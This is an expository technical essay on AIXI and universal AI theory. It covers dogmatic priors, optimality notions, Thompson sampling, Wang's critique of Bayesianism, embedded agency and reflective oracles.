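Suppose models A and B both started with a weight of 1 and now have weights of 0.02 and 0.08. The mixture's record is then the average, 0.05. A new model replaces A and gives the next reward a probability of 0.9, while B gives it 0.3. The table compares the rule with a simpler one, under which the new model inherits A's weight.

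| Rule | New model's starting weight | Its share of the total | Its share after the next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | 0.05 | 38% | 65% |
| Inherited weight | 0.02 | 20% | 43% |

The agent estimates each action's value under each model, using that model's own plan, and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. This is simpler than AIXI's expectimax because the average does not include the benefit of finding out which model is right.

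Yang-Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on the agent's value estimates $\hat V_t$. They compare these with the estimates $V_t$ of an ideal sequence of models, which can change only when a new model arrives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{E}\bigl[(\hat V_t-V_t)^2\bigr]\ \le\ 4kH^3r_{\max}^2\ln|M|$$

Here $k$ is the number of changes, $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $|M|$ is the number of models the agent has ever had. For 10 changes, a horizon of 5, a largest reward of 1 and 100 models, the limit is about 23,000. Over a million cycles, the average squared difference is at most about 0.023. The expectation assumes that the ideal sequence generates what the agent sees, so there is no guarantee if all the supplied models are poor. The theorem limits errors in estimated value but doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses.

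In their experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues simulated a person by drawing predicates from a pool of useful ones and a pool of useless ones. Every 4,000 steps, a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight, and the share of useful predicates rose by 5 percentage points.

In the first test, rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played rock again whenever it had just won with rock, and otherwise played at random. U-Tree, an older method based on decision trees, quickly found the two predicates needed to describe this behaviour and was more stable, but DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally too. The second test was a taxi that had to collect and deliver passengers on a 2 × 5 grid, and the third was the epidemic. In both, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree, which could not handle tasks that need many predicates together. DynamicHedgeAIXI also improved sooner than the version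 with inherited weights, especially in the taxi test.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert". The expert has to know which features of the history matter, and that is often the hardest part of the problem. They suggest generating predicates semi-automatically.

### Does built-in knowledge last?

Richard Sutton argues in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building domain knowledge into a program usually helps only at first. Progress then stalls, and the program is overtaken by others that rely on search and learning, general methods that can use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

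Go has since become the standard example. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat that version 100 games to 0. MuZero later reached a similar level without using the rules in its planning. Language models are a mixed case. As Sutton would predict, nobody writes out medical knowledge as rules for them, but they learn it from text that people wrote. This is much closer to Hutter's idea of knowledge as training than to an agent that discovers everything for itself.

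The theory of universal prediction partly supports Sutton. A text $z$ lowers the limit on total squared error by at most $[K(\mu)-K(\mu\mid z)]\ln2$, however long the agent runs. This maximum is about 6,900 in the hospital example. It is negligible over a billion predictions, but it could determine whether the program is useful for a rare disease with only a few hundred cases. The epidemic agent's blind spot also fits Sutton's argument, since more data could not make up for a predicate that nobody had written.

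The formula does not cover knowledge that saves computation, such as a good rule for pruning a search. Programs can increasingly find this kind of knowledge too. For example, Gestrin and Seipp's evolved heuristics beat the hand-made ones. Hutter sees no need in theory to build in explicit knowledge, but in practice he recommends giving an agent special-purpose algorithms from the start, mainly to simplify its inputs and outputs and so reduce the computation it needs.

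## How much depends on the choice of prior

A designer who gives a universal agent no special knowledge still has to choose the universal computer used to measure the length of its hypotheses, and this choice fixes the prior. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". His forecasts that it would learn to play minimax, answer questions from examples and search for the minimum of a function depend on that optimality, because an agent that is poor at collecting reward may do none of them.

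### Kinds of optimality

AIXI has the highest expected reward when one averages over all computable environments with the weights of its own prior, which Genewein and colleagues call the precise sense in which it is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy π in environment ν. AIXI gets the top score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same weights.

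A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not weight the environments. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

The most demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to converge to that of the best policy, whichever environment in the class is true. An agent that met this standard would eventually play chess about as well as anyone could against its opponent. Hutter's claim about classical AI requires something close to this standard.

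### Why the universal computer matters less for prediction

One universal computer can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, no program has to grow by more than 1,000 bits, so no hypothesis loses more than a factor of $2^{1000}$ in weight. For prediction without actions, *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the general relation between the priors $M_U$ and $M_V$ of two universal computers. There are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

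$$c\,M_U(x)\le M_V(x)\le C\,M_U(x)$$

For this reason researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of computer as unimportant.

A factor of $2^{1000}$ raises the limit on a predictor's total squared error by only 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, because the limit depends only on the factor's logarithm. Over a million predictions, that is less than 0.001 per prediction. The predictor also keeps receiving data regardless of what it predicts, so the data can correct a bad prior.

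An agent's actions are more sensitive to the prior than its predictions are. Changing the prior's weights by even a factor of 2 can change which action the agent chooses, and an agent that rejects an action never sees the result that might have corrected a bad prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes that AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorem that limits the prior's effect on prediction.

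### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value is the weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The construction starts with a computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ.

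Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

With ε = 0.1, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, which normalise to 10/11 and 1/11. Suppose the agent has already learned that the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 in every cycle.

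| Action | Value in ν (weight 0.91) | Value in ξ (weight 0.09) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pull right | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.09 |

The agent pulls left, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time. Both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to what the agent sees when it pulls left, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 10 to 1 even after a billion pulls. A single reward from the right lever would refute ν, but the agent is 91% sure that trying this lever would end all future reward. The limit of 0.09 already includes the best possible use of anything it might learn.

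The general theorem applies to every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε above 0. It guarantees a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's action is the only optimal one after any history $h$ that agrees with π and satisfies

$$V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$$

The proof shows that the agent follows π whenever it expects a value greater than ε from doing so, because departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent may depart only when it expects ε or less from π, and so has almost nothing to lose.

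By the usual measure, the computer behind this prior is close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run an ordinary computer's programs with $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. Switching a predictor to this computer would raise the limit on its total squared error by only about 3, but the same change can determine every action an agent ever takes.

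### Every policy is an AIXI

If the agent has a finite lifetime, it can go through only finitely many histories. The chosen policy has a positive value after each of them, since ξ always assigns some probability to reward. If ε is set below the smallest of these values, the agent will never deviate from the policy. So for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy exactly for its whole life. With an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards, one can choose a prior that brings AIXI's initial value arbitrarily close to that of any given computable policy, in every environment.

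The intelligence measure depends just as much on the choice of prior. With suitable weights, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the minimum under a different universal prior.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. The computer that defines this prior treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the computer flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so the program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 whatever the agent does. All actions then have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

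The computable variant AIXItl has an additional weakness. Leike's thesis constructs a computer that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic while running each program, and reports an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the computer gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But a proof system based on Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the search never succeeds. It therefore cannot verify any program's claimed value, and AIXItl's list of approved programs stays empty.

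### Pareto optimality and convergence

AIXI is Pareto optimal under all these priors, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too in the class of all computable environments, even one that resigns every chess game. If policy A does better than policy B in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes B's action and 0 forever if it does not. B does better there, so A is not at least as good as B in every environment.

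Asymptotic optimality fails for a different reason. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI lacks this property under every universal prior, not only strange ones. An example is an environment μ where staying put gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, and exploring gives no reward for so long that almost all the discounted reward is gone. AIXI must eventually stop exploring there, by the same kind of argument that shows no program can implement AIXI. Otherwise the value it expects from exploring would approach 0, while μ's prior weight keeps the expected value of staying put above a fixed minimum.

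Another computable environment behaves like μ until after that point, and then makes exploring worth 1. AIXI never explores after the change, so its value stays 1/2 below the optimum. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

### What follows for classical techniques

Suppose a chess program wins only one game in five. For a small enough ε, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will copy the program's moves as long as their expected reward under ξ is more than ε. The agent still applies Bayes' rule and expectimax, but it predicts a near-certain penalty for any better move. In the same way, AIXI can keep giving answers that are right only a third of the time in a yes-or-no prediction task, where tossing a coin would do better.

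AIXI's equation therefore does not imply minimax play, learning from examples or competent search until someone specifies the prior. Hutter's arguments that these abilities will emerge need the further premise that the prior does not discourage the agent from trying the actions needed to acquire them.

The theorems do not imply that an ordinary universal computer would give such a bad prior, and Leike and Hutter regard the computers in their constructions as unnatural. The problem also disappears in some settings. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead succeeds at sequence prediction, because it ignores anything that might happen later. A Bayesian agent also converges to the best policy if it considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which it can always get back to every state, and if its effective horizon grows without limit. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so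 a dogmatic prior cannot make the agent expect a permanent penalty for exploring. But AIXI's class includes environments with permanent traps, and many real problems have such traps too.

### Looking for a natural computer

One could try to rule out contrived computers by requiring the chosen computer and some reference computer to have short interpreters for each other. This limits how much bias a designer can hide in the choice, but someone still has to choose the reference computer. For the dogmatic computer, one of the two interpreters is also only 4 bits long. The length of the other depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, and many bad policies are simple, so it can be short too.

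In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference computer. He treated computers as states in a random process that moves from one computer to another with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter. A stable distribution for this process would have provided a natural weight for each computer, but he found that none exists.

A designer also cannot avoid choosing a universal computer by averaging over all of them. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such averages give exactly the same class of priors as single universal computers, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing one computer.

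### Adding exploration

Another approach keeps the prior but makes the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) normally acts like AIXI. When it expects to gain enough information, it switches to a policy that maximises information gain and follows it for a whole effective horizon, the time that covers nearly all of the discounted reward. A shorter period of exploration might miss rewards that appear only after a long sequence of unrewarded actions.

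If the effective horizon grows slowly enough, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal under any universal prior, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy goes to 0. However, Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. The random moves of Kim and Lee's agent carry a similar risk.

### Thompson sampling

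Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by acting on one hypothesis at a time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to countable classes of environments, including the class of all computable ones. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current Bayesian weights.
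2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights with what happened, and draw again.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of about 460 cycles covers 99% of the discounted reward. The algorithm gradually raises this percentage.

In the lever example, suppose for simplicity that the only alternative to ν is an environment in which the right lever gives a reward of 1. The agent draws this alternative with probability 1/11 each time, and pulls the right lever when it does. The chance that it has not pulled the right lever after 50 draws is below 1%. If the lever gives the reward, this refutes ν at once and the agent keeps pulling right.

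Leike and colleagues proved that, for every environment μ in the class,

$$\mathbf{E}\bigl[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})\bigr]\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy and the expectation is over the histories it produces in μ. Roughly, if the agent draws an environment that promises too much, the disappointing rewards count against it. If it draws one that promises too little, it may learn nothing, but it will later draw a better one and earn more than the pessimistic one predicted. The guarantee allows occasional bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to 0.

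The theorem holds for any prior that gives every environment a positive weight, so a bad prior can no longer mislead the agent forever. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a bad prior can still mislead the agent for longer than any real agent would last. If the useful alternative in the lever example had weight $2^{-100}$, the agent would need about 10³⁰ draws on average before it tried the right lever.

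Thompson sampling can also be worse than AIXI when the prior is good. Leike and colleagues give an example with one slot machine that always pays slightly less than 1 and $n$ others. One of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With 100 others and a safe payment of 0.999, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stays with the safe machine and loses 0.1 over 100 pulls compared with always playing the best machine. A Thompson sampling agent that draws a new environment after every pull tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

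The most serious drawback is that the agent may do permanent damage. If ν is the true environment, the threat is real, and testing it with a pull reduces all later rewards to 0. The agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better after that. An agent that avoids every possible trap may miss a reward behind one, so it cannot be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result for environments that allow recovery from mistakes. In these environments, under mild conditions on the discount, the gap between the agent's average reward per cycle and that of the best policy goes to 0.

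The repaired agent is no longer AIXI. It still uses Bayes' rule and plans ahead, but it plans in one sampled environment instead of over the whole mixture, so it cannot weigh the value of information against the reward lost in gathering it. The rule for sampling environments comes from statistics, not from AIXI's equation.

### Training data as the remedy

Genewein and colleagues write that the choice of universal computer may cause problems in practice as well as in theory. They suggest that the solution may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

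Young's results support this for prediction. If the weights in a mixture over all universal computers are updated on a set of sequences from one source, the new mixture is again the prior of some universal computer, so training in effect replaces the original computer with one that suits the data. If the true source has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ in the mixture, the predictor's total excess loss is less than 1,000 bits, however many sequences there are. Over a million sequences, that averages less than 0.001 bits each. A poor initial choice can make the total arbitrarily large, but it remains finite.

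An agent needs data about the consequences of actions. Records of other agents pulling the right lever and continuing to earn rewards would make ν's threat much less plausible, but only if the agent assumes that the same rules apply to it, because a dogmatic environment that punishes only this agent is consistent with any number of such records. Young's theory makes a similar assumption by treating all sequences as independent draws from one source. Genewein and colleagues note that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. The designer must also decide which sources are interesting, and the trained agent's behaviour will depend on that decision much as AIXI's depends on its prior.

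## Philosophical objections to a universal framework

Some objections to AIXI would remain even with a better prior or a faster approximation. Some critics argue that the framework fits too much to explain anything, or that it specifies behaviour without explaining how to produce it. Others argue that unlimited computing power removes the need for intelligence, or that no real agent is separate from its environment in the way AIXI is.

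### Does the framework exclude anything?

The charge of emptiness has three premises:

1. Every behaviour maximises expected utility for some combination of utility function and beliefs.
2. If a framework fits every behaviour, showing that a technique fits it gives no information about the technique.
3. Much of Hutter's case for AIXI consists of showing that techniques fit it.

The first premise is true. A designer can make any policy optimal by rewarding exactly what it does, and unusual beliefs can have the same effect. A robot that drives in circles all day is maximising its expected battery charge if it believes that circling charges the battery. Even sensible choices rarely reveal utilities and beliefs separately. Someone who pays $3 for an umbrella may think that there is a 30% chance of rain and that getting wet is as bad as losing $10, or that the figures are 60% and $5.

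The best reply to the objection that some utility and prior can make any behaviour optimal is to fix both before looking at the behaviour. If rain has a probability of 20% and getting wet is as bad as losing $10, paying $3 to stay dry is a mistake. Once the utility and prior are fixed, usually only one policy is optimal, though ties are possible. Similarly, Newton's second law fits any motion if one can choose the forces freely, but it makes precise predictions once combined with a law of gravitation.

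The axioms of probability alone exclude much less. They allow someone to be certain that the next winning lottery numbers will be 1 to 6, but not to give rain a probability of 0.5 and no rain 0.51, because the two must add up to 1.

AIXI constrains the prior more than the axioms do, because it weights environments by program length. But the choice of universal computer is left open, and for almost any policy, some choice yields a dogmatic prior that justifies it. Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the options, since Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Appealing to AIXI therefore works as a reply only for someone who specifies the computer in advance.

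This requirement separates Hutter's stronger examples from the weaker ones. To get minimax play from AIμ, Hutter put a minimax opponent into the environment, so the result does little to explain why minimax is a good method. His argument about supervised learning is stronger because neither the reward for correct answers nor the preference for short programs presupposes a learning method. Proving the missing steps of that argument for a specified computer would be evidence for the claim.

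### What to compute and how to compute it

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) quotes the vision researcher David Marr, who in 1977 described a result in AI as a series of steps. The researcher isolates an information-processing problem, formulates a theory of what to compute, constructs an algorithm and shows that it works. Marr later treated the theory, the algorithm and the hardware as three levels of explanation.

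Multiplication shows how much the theory can leave open. One can multiply two ten-digit numbers by repeated addition, which may take billions of additions, or by the method taught in schools, which takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Both give the same product, so the instruction "output the product" doesn't determine which method to use.

The objection to Hutter's claim is that AIXI's equation defines only a function from histories to actions, which many programs can compute or approximate. Alpha–beta pruning and A* are techniques these programs can use to reach an answer faster than exhaustive search would. The equation would be the same without them, so it can't contain them.

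Russell and Subramanian also distinguish an agent function from the program that implements it. They call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started computing. A chess program can be calculatively rational and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

The defence is that defining a problem is an achievement in itself. Hutter argued that nobody had yet defined the AI problem well, and offered AIXI as a mathematical definition. Algorithms depend on such definitions. For example, proving alpha–beta pruning correct means showing that it returns the minimax value, which requires a definition of minimax. Marr himself also put the theory before the algorithm.

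Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but add that an assumption can make a model both intractable and too unlike what it is meant to explain.

A good definition does not necessarily lead to good programs. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought researchers should first establish what a system could do in principle and worry about efficiency later. Russell and Subramanian think this approach was probably right in the field's early years. They suspect, but have not proved, that simple designs that meet the ideal in principle are poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine.

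The evidence is mixed. Alpha–beta pruning directly improves on full minimax. But AIXItl, which stays close to AIXI's definition, is far too slow to use, and Kim and Lee's agent, which drops AIXI's lookahead, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW when computation was tightly limited. The defence shows that AIXI can serve as a definition, but not that it includes every known methodology, because the "computational aspects" it leaves out are the methodology of search algorithms.

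### Wang's definition of intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist, thinks AIXI defines the wrong problem. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system is finite, so it has to manage its own memory and processing power. It works in real time, which means new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value with delay. It is also open to tasks and information of any content, including evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

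Wang's argument against AIXI runs as follows:

1. A theory may simplify its subject but must keep the subject's defining features.
2. Coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a defining feature of intelligence.
3. AIXI has unlimited resources.

AIXI would then be a theory of something other than intelligence. Wang points out that people don't usually call it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang also argues that systems with limited resources don't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as their resources grow.

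Shane Legg and Hutter reject the second premise. They wrote in 2007 that including resource limits in a definition of intelligence is "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human. Wang replies that all tests of intelligence have an explicit or implicit time limit.

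The rat example is a good argument against measuring intelligence by efficiency alone. It is weaker against Wang, who doesn't count an agent as more intelligent for having a smaller brain, and both the rat and the human have to manage limited resources. The example of the powerful computer is more effective, because Wang's definition awkwardly implies that a machine could stop needing intelligence for a task by getting faster. Wang accepts this, holding that a task needs only computation once a program has a suitable algorithm and enough time to run it. By this standard, a chess program with a fixed algorithm and enough time is not intelligent, so AIXI would not be a theory of intelligence even if it included every such technique.

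Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "intelligence". Wang grants that Legg and Hutter's definition is exact and simple, and doesn't call it wrong, but objects that it departs from ordinary usage and gives too little guidance for building systems.

Wang counts a system as adaptive if it adjusts to its past experience, even if the future differs from the past and the adjustment makes things worse. A system could therefore be intelligent without achieving much. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) prefer Wang's condition to purely task-based definitions such as AIXI's, but they also want some reference to capabilities.

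Bounded optimality seems to meet Wang's demand that a framework account for limited resources. Wang objects that bounded optimality selects a program from a given set, whereas a system with insufficient resources has to assemble new procedures as it runs. But a program that assembles procedures is itself a program, and Russell and Subramanian's set includes every program the machine can run. For any machine that can run Wang's own design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), the set would include it.

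Another of Wang's criticisms is mistaken. Wang writes that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. In AIXI's environments, the probabilities can depend on the whole history, so an action can change everything that happens afterwards, although the rule that connects histories to the environment's responses stays fixed.

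### Wang's case against Bayesianism

Wang also argues that Bayes' rule cannot be a general method for learning from experience. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993), Wang separates the background knowledge that goes into choosing a prior from the evidence that an agent can learn afterwards. Evidence must meet three conditions before an agent can apply Bayes' rule to it:

1. It is a statement that the agent now takes to be true or false, with no degrees in between.
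2. It is among the statements to which the prior assigns a probability.
3. Its prior probability is above 0.

Background knowledge has no such restrictions. It can include statistics, rough estimates and facts about things not covered by the agent's statements. An agent that receives this knowledge too late may have no way to learn it. If the set of statements is finite, the agent can also learn only a limited number of new facts, because each one settles both a statement and its negation.

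Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, relaxes the first condition. If new evidence changes the probability of $A$ to $m$, the agent's new probability for any statement $x$ is

$$P'(x)=m\,P(x\mid A)+(1-m)\,P(x\mid\neg A)$$

But this replaces the old opinion about $A$ completely. Suppose a doctor who has treated 1,000 patients thinks a drug will help the next patient with probability 0.9. A colleague who has treated two patients says 0.5. If the doctor takes 0.5 as the new value of $m$, the evidence from the 1,000 patients no longer affects the probability. The number 0.9 doesn't record how much evidence supports it, so Wang concludes that a belief needs more than one number, and NARS uses two.

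A Bayesian can answer that the extra information is in the rest of the probability distribution. Suppose the doctor initially considers all success rates equally likely.

| Successes so far | Probability that the next treatment succeeds | The same probability after two more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both doctors start with a probability of 0.50, but the one with little evidence changes it much more. Neither doctor needs a second number, because each has a distribution over success rates as well as a probability for the next patient.

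AIXI also meets all three conditions. Its evidence is always an exact observation. If a colleague says "0.5", AIXI learns for certain that the colleague said it, and can weigh the remark by the colleague's record. Its mixture gives every finite sequence of observations and rewards a positive probability. AIXI doesn't need to add an entry to a list of statements for a new concept, because some program already generates the observations that involve it.

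This answer depends on a set of hypotheses that no computer can handle. An agent with a smaller set can meet something it has no hypothesis for. DynamicHedgeAIXI can add a new model while it runs, but its designers had to invent a rule for the model's starting weight because Bayes' rule doesn't provide one. According to *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), the statistician Leonard Savage similarly conceded that Bayesian decision theory applies only to "small worlds", and not where it is difficult to form a prior or list the possible states.

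Others have treated these limits as a reason to extend the theory. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz acknowledged that the classical notion of rationality implicitly assumes enough computing power to find the best action. He proposed adapting methods that are optimal with infinite resources so that they work with limited resources. Wang's argument is a good reason to do this, but it doesn't show that probability is the wrong starting point.

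### Two agents that cannot model each other

Insufficient knowledge is a problem even for AIXI, because no hypothesis in its mixture describes a world that contains AIXI. Suppose two AIXI agents, A and B, play matching pennies forever. In each round, each agent chooses heads or tails. A earns 1 if the choices match, and B earns 1 if they differ.

A's environment consists of the rules and B. Every hypothesis in A's mixture is a computable environment, but B's policy is not computable, so the true environment has no weight in the mixture. The limit of $\ln(1/w)$ on A's total squared error then doesn't apply. B has the same problem with A. (If the game has a fixed end, B's policy is a finite table that some program contains, but this program may be so long that its weight is negligible.)

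Simply adding agents like B to A's hypotheses doesn't help. To find the best action under the larger mixture, A would have to answer questions that agents like B cannot. A would then be a more powerful kind of agent, and its hypotheses would again leave out agents of its own kind.

Computable versions have a similar difficulty. AIXItl considers only programs that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, but takes far more than $t$ steps itself.

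Real agents are part of the world and may meet others like themselves. A theory that excludes such worlds from its agent's hypotheses can't be a complete ideal for real agents.

AIXI's defenders can reply that the mixture still predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever produces the data. If B started to alternate between heads and tails, for example, A would soon notice. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but point out that the known guarantees for AIXI's actions require more than good prediction. If no hypothesis in the mixture is true, the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever and it may misjudge causes. Nobody knows whether AIXI would still act well in that case.

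### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the wider problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary separating her from her surroundings, is smaller than the world, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

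Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI can consider an environment in which all rewards stop after something crushes its computer. But it always plans as if it will keep choosing actions by the same rule, because its policy isn't part of the environment.

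When an agent is part of the world it reasons about, even simple choices are hard to analyse. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is 0, and the expected value given that it takes the $10 is 0 divided by 0. AIXI avoids this because its actions are inputs to the environment and have no probabilities.

An agent that reasons by proof can choose $5 over $10 because of what it proves about itself. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and otherwise takes the $10. If it found such a proof, it would take the $5, and the second part of the statement would be true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this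 about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$. With enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask how an agent can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more intelligent successor, and how it can prevent parts of itself from pursuing different goals. They consider these problems different in kind from those AIXI solves, so a good approximation of AIXI would not be enough to solve them.

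### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its environment is to use one universal mixture to predict its actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment that gives no observations and returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They showed that for some sequences of actions the joint mixture never reliably learns this rule, whereas the ordinary mixture, which predicts only observations and rewards, learns it whatever the agent does.

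Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment of this computable kind, even if an adversary chooses the actions. No one knows whether the same holds for environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that cause the failure.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model still needs a designer outside the universe to choose the agent's bits.

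### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way for agents to have accurate beliefs about others of their own kind. Their reflective oracle, which researchers later applied to Self-AIXI, reports whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It may answer at random only if the probability equals the threshold.

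In matching pennies, let A play heads if the oracle answers that B's probability of heads is above 1/2, and tails otherwise. Let B play tails if the oracle answers that A's probability of heads is above 1/2, and heads otherwise. If B's probability of heads were above 1/2, A would always play heads, so B would always play tails. If it were below 1/2, A would always play tails, so B would always play heads. Both cases are contradictions, so B's probability must be exactly 1/2. This requires the oracle to answer at random about A, which it can do only if A's probability is also 1/2. The result is the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

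Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate such an agent through successive corrections. But the agent still has unlimited computing power and knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

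### Agents that predict themselves

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theory of embedded agents that meet each other. Their agents consider universes instead of environments. A universe includes the agent's own policy as well as everything around it, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its choices can then be evidence about other agents.

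The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what this changes. Two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the agent expects its copy to make the same choice with probability $q$, whatever that choice is.

$$\text{cooperate: }3q\qquad\text{defect: }q+5(1-q)=5-4q$$

Cooperating has the higher expected value if $q$ is above 5/7. An agent that follows causal decision theory would still defect, because the theory counts only the effects of an action, and the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and a defender of causal decision theory need not accept that cooperation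 is rational here.

The main theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives the actual universe a positive weight. Under this assumption, the agents converge to policies that are nearly the best responses to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agents never take, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

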